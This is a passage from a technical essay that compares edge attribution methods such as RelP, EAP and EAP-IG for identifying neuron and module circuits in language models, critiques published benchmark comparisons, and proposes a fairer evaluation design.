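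The experiment ranks edges but ablates only neurons. An edge affects the result only by helping to keep the neurons at its two ends. A neuron that is kept receives everything it normally would from the other neurons in the circuit, including through edges that the method pruned.

Two graphs with no edges in common can therefore get the same score. Suppose that neuron A drives C and neuron B drives D. One method finds these two edges, while another wrongly connects A to D and B to C. Both graphs keep all four neurons, so the ablation is identical and gives the same faithfulness and completeness.

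The number of edges is also a poor measure of a circuit's size. Two methods can each keep 50,000 edges but different numbers of neurons, because one method's strongest edges may be spread over many neurons while the other's share the same few. Keeping more neurons usually raises faithfulness, so part of RelP's lead could come from its edges being spread over more neurons. Plotting the scores against the number of neurons kept would show whether this happened.

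The earlier node experiment suggests that the edge ranking may not have added much. About 200 neurons, chosen by RelP's node scores alone, gave nearly perfect faithfulness. They can have at most 19,900 edges between them, so keeping every edge would apparently match or beat the 100,000-edge circuit with a fifth as many edges. This comparison is rough, because the two experiments may differ in details such as whether they averaged scores over examples. Even so, the edge experiment needs a control that ranks each edge only by the node scores of its two ends.

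### Edges between attention heads and MLP blocks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) comes closer to testing edges. Its nodes are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. To leave an edge out of a circuit, it replaces the source node's output along that edge with the value from a counterfactual input. The source's other edges can keep their normal values, so a circuit with the wrong edges should score worse.

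Arora and colleagues tested RelP on this benchmark with the integrated circuit-model distance, or CMD:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − faithfulness(C_k)| dk

where C_k is the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges. Lower is better, and zero means that circuits of every size behave like the full model. CMD penalises a circuit for outperforming the model as well as for falling short. If faithfulness were 1.1 at every size, CMD would be 0.1, the same as if it were 0.9 throughout. The benchmark's other score, CPR, would rate the first case higher.

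These are the CMD scores for Llama 3.1. The tasks are the sentences about John and Mary, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of science questions. EAP is edge attribution patching, which uses the ordinary gradient.

| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP, best variant | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
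| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

RelP and EAP tie on average, although Arora and colleagues say that these results confirm RelP as the best attribution method on the benchmark. Averaging the rounded task scores to a third decimal place puts EAP slightly ahead, at 0.080 against RelP's 0.084, but that gap is too small to be meaningful. As they report, RelP has the best score on three tasks, but it ties with other methods on two of them and leads alone only on ARC Challenge. On ARC Easy, both EAP and EAP-IG-inputs did better than RelP.

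The choice of results also favored RelP. Arora and colleagues put RelP's modified gradients into both EAP and EAP-IG-inputs, then reported only the better variant. If that was EAP-IG-inputs, RelP also needed several steps and lost its advantage in compute. Choosing the better variant on each task would give the ordinary gradient an average of 0.078.

In the table, averaging gradients along a path, as IG does, didn't help overall either, at least on this model and with this score. EAP-IG-inputs beat plain EAP only on arithmetic, by 0.01, and did worse on two tasks. One possible reason is that the benchmark's counterfactual inputs are small edits of the originals, so the ordinary gradient is already fairly accurate.

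CMD is also poor at comparing small circuits, which are the ones people can read. It gives every proportion of edges equal weight, so a method whose circuits were useless below 1% of the edges and perfect above that would still score about 0.01. All four attribution methods score 0.01 on the names task, but their smallest circuits could be very different.

These results seem to conflict with *Matryoshka attribution*, where RelP did much worse than IG on the same benchmark. That comparison ranked whole modules, not the edges between them, and scored them with CPR. Leaving out components that oppose the right answer raises CPR but can worsen CMD, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

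### Turning scores into a circuit

Turning a ranking of edges into a circuit takes another step, because the highest-scoring edges may not connect to one another. The benchmark uses a greedy algorithm that starts at the output and works backward, adding the highest-scoring edges into the components already selected. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed only this step, and their results show how much a comparison of methods can depend on it.

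They first checked whether the scores were stable by calculating them on ten resamples of the training data. Between resamples, the score changed sign for 9.1% of the edges on the names task in GPT-2 and 6.5% on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. These scores are averages over a whole dataset, so the scores for a single prompt are probably less stable.

Removing the unstable edges improved the results in some cases and made them much worse in others. On the names task, it improved Gemma-2's CMD from 0.056 to 0.035 but worsened Qwen-2.5's from 0.025 to 0.285. The change for Qwen-2.5 is larger than the gap between any two attribution methods in the Llama table, even though the same method produced the underlying scores.

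Nikankin and colleagues found that ranking edges by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, can also select too many edges that oppose the right answer. In the validation data they used to choose their settings, reserving a share of the circuit for positive edges lowered GPT-2's CMD on the names task from 0.041 to 0.022. On the test data, their chosen combination improved CMD in four of six cases, by less than 0.003 each time. The neuron-edge experiment also ranked edges by size alone, so a difference between IG and RelP in how many negative edges rank near the top could have affected its result.

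Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the greedy algorithm with integer linear programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest possible total score. The totals rose significantly, but faithfulness hardly improved. The researchers conclude that attribution scores differ from the true importance of edges. Another possibility is that the effects of edges aren't additive. If two edges back each other up, their joint importance isn't the sum of their separate importances, however accurate each score is.

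### Whether circuits recur from one input to the next

The scores so far describe how a model handles a task in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes task-level circuits from query-level circuits, which explain the output for one prompt. Researchers have mainly developed and evaluated EAP, EAP-IG and related methods on whole tasks, where averaging reduces the noise from individual examples. The survey also lists newer ways of scoring edges, including EAP-GP and PEAP, which handles edges between token positions. Neither shows how IG and RelP compare on edges between neurons.

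A traced graph like the one for the Dallas question is a query-level circuit. Li and Subramani tested how much of such a circuit recurs across inputs, using six tasks and five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of units with EAP-IG and RelP. They then collected the units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits and measured what share of each example's circuit these common units made up.

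| | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

These figures are medians over models and tasks. From one example to the next, circuits of whole modules contain mostly the same modules, but circuits of neurons are almost entirely different. The choice between IG and RelP has little effect on this overlap.

Part of the reason may be the size of the circuits. These models have at least 229,376 MLP neurons, so the top 10% contains more than 20,000, and many of those will be near the cutoff. But Li and Subramani also tried smaller circuits, down to 1% of the neurons, and reuse was still far lower than for modules.

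They scored nodes and gave each circuit the edges between its nodes, so they did not measure how often edges recur. The results still imply that few edges do, since an edge can recur only if both of its neurons do. If the common neurons make up 4% of a circuit, pairs of common neurons make up about 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of all pairs. Averaging neuron edges over a varied task would therefore mix many edges that matter on only a few inputs.

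Setting the few neurons that did recur to zero generally lowered accuracy by much more than doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The recurring neurons were also specific to their task, whereas the module circuits were not. Under EAP-IG, ablating a task's own module circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Under RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

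Li and Subramani also found that the two methods select different circuits for the same task. The overlap, measured as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, was 0.23 for modules and 0.16 for neurons. At the module level, pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

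IG and RelP agreed much more closely in Pythia-1B, where they shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. Selection size may explain much of the difference, since rankings tend to diverge further down. The models Li and Subramani compared also all have gated MLPs, which Pythia lacks. With gated MLPs, the half rule should make RelP give less weight than IG to early layers when the two inputs are similar. EAP-IG circuits did use early layers more than RelP circuits did, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

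Results also vary with the wording of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that a circuit found with one fixed template doesn't always generalise to paraphrases. Their own method identifies what the gradients of several paraphrases have in common, and needs no counterfactual inputs. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, they report results comparable to or better than those of EAP and its variants. The method ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices, so it can't be used to determine which edges are right, but their work suggests that any edge is worth testing on several wordings of the same question.

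### A fairer comparison

A fair comparison of IG and RelP would start with the same fixed set of neurons for both. Including the neurons that either method ranks highly would avoid favouring one method. The set should also include some neurons that are active on the counterfactual input but inactive on the actual one, because RelP with a zero baseline gives almost no weight to the edges that suppress these neurons.

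Each method would then produce two sets of weights, one for direct effects and one for total effects. Switching between them in RelP only requires turning its stop-gradients on or off. For direct effects, IG also requires holding the outputs of the intermediate MLPs fixed. If RelP outperformed IG in both comparisons, the advantage would come from relevance propagation. If the advantage disappeared when both methods measured direct effects, the published result would mainly be due to the stop-gradients.

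The comparison also needs a reference that depends on neither method. Ablating each source in the original model and recording the change in every target would provide one, and would take about 1,000 runs per prompt for each kind of effect. Measuring the direct effects twice, once with attention patterns and normalisation free to change and once with both held constant, would also show how much of RelP's error comes from treating them as constants.

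This test should exclude the form of IG that moves one source at a time, because given enough steps it equals the reference by definition and would automatically rank first. The useful methods to compare are IG-inputs, IG over a whole layer, and the ordinary gradient. The IG integrals should be accurate enough that further accuracy wouldn't change the ranking, and the midpoint sums that Cheng and colleagues use would help with that.

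Attribution flow needs a separate check because it concerns the output, not the target. This check cuts a single edge by giving the target its own copy of the residual stream, in which the source contributes its baseline value. All other neurons read the normal stream. *MINAR* (2026), which adapts EAP and EAP-IG to networks that process graphs, says this kind of patching takes one forward pass per edge. Half a million passes per prompt would be too many, but a few thousand sampled edges should be enough. The most informative edges would be those that only one of the two methods, IG or RelP, ranks highly. Using the same node scores in both methods' flows would ensure that any difference came from the edge weights.

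Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose activation patching as a standard for RelP when they presented it as a way to approximate patching more faithfully. A supporter of RelP might still object that its weights are shares of the target's value and shouldn't have to match the effects of removal. This objection is stronger when sources back each other up, because cutting either edge alone may change nothing.

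A second test could deal with backups by cutting many edges at once. It would keep all 1,000 neurons in the model and cut every edge outside the proposed circuit, so each target receives normal values only from the sources the method connected to it. Because the set of neurons is fixed, a method couldn't score better by spreading its edges over more neurons. The researcher would repeat this on individual prompts and their paraphrases, and include the control that ranks edges by the node scores of their two ends. If that control did as well as IG and RelP, there would be little reason to calculate edge weights to find a circuit.
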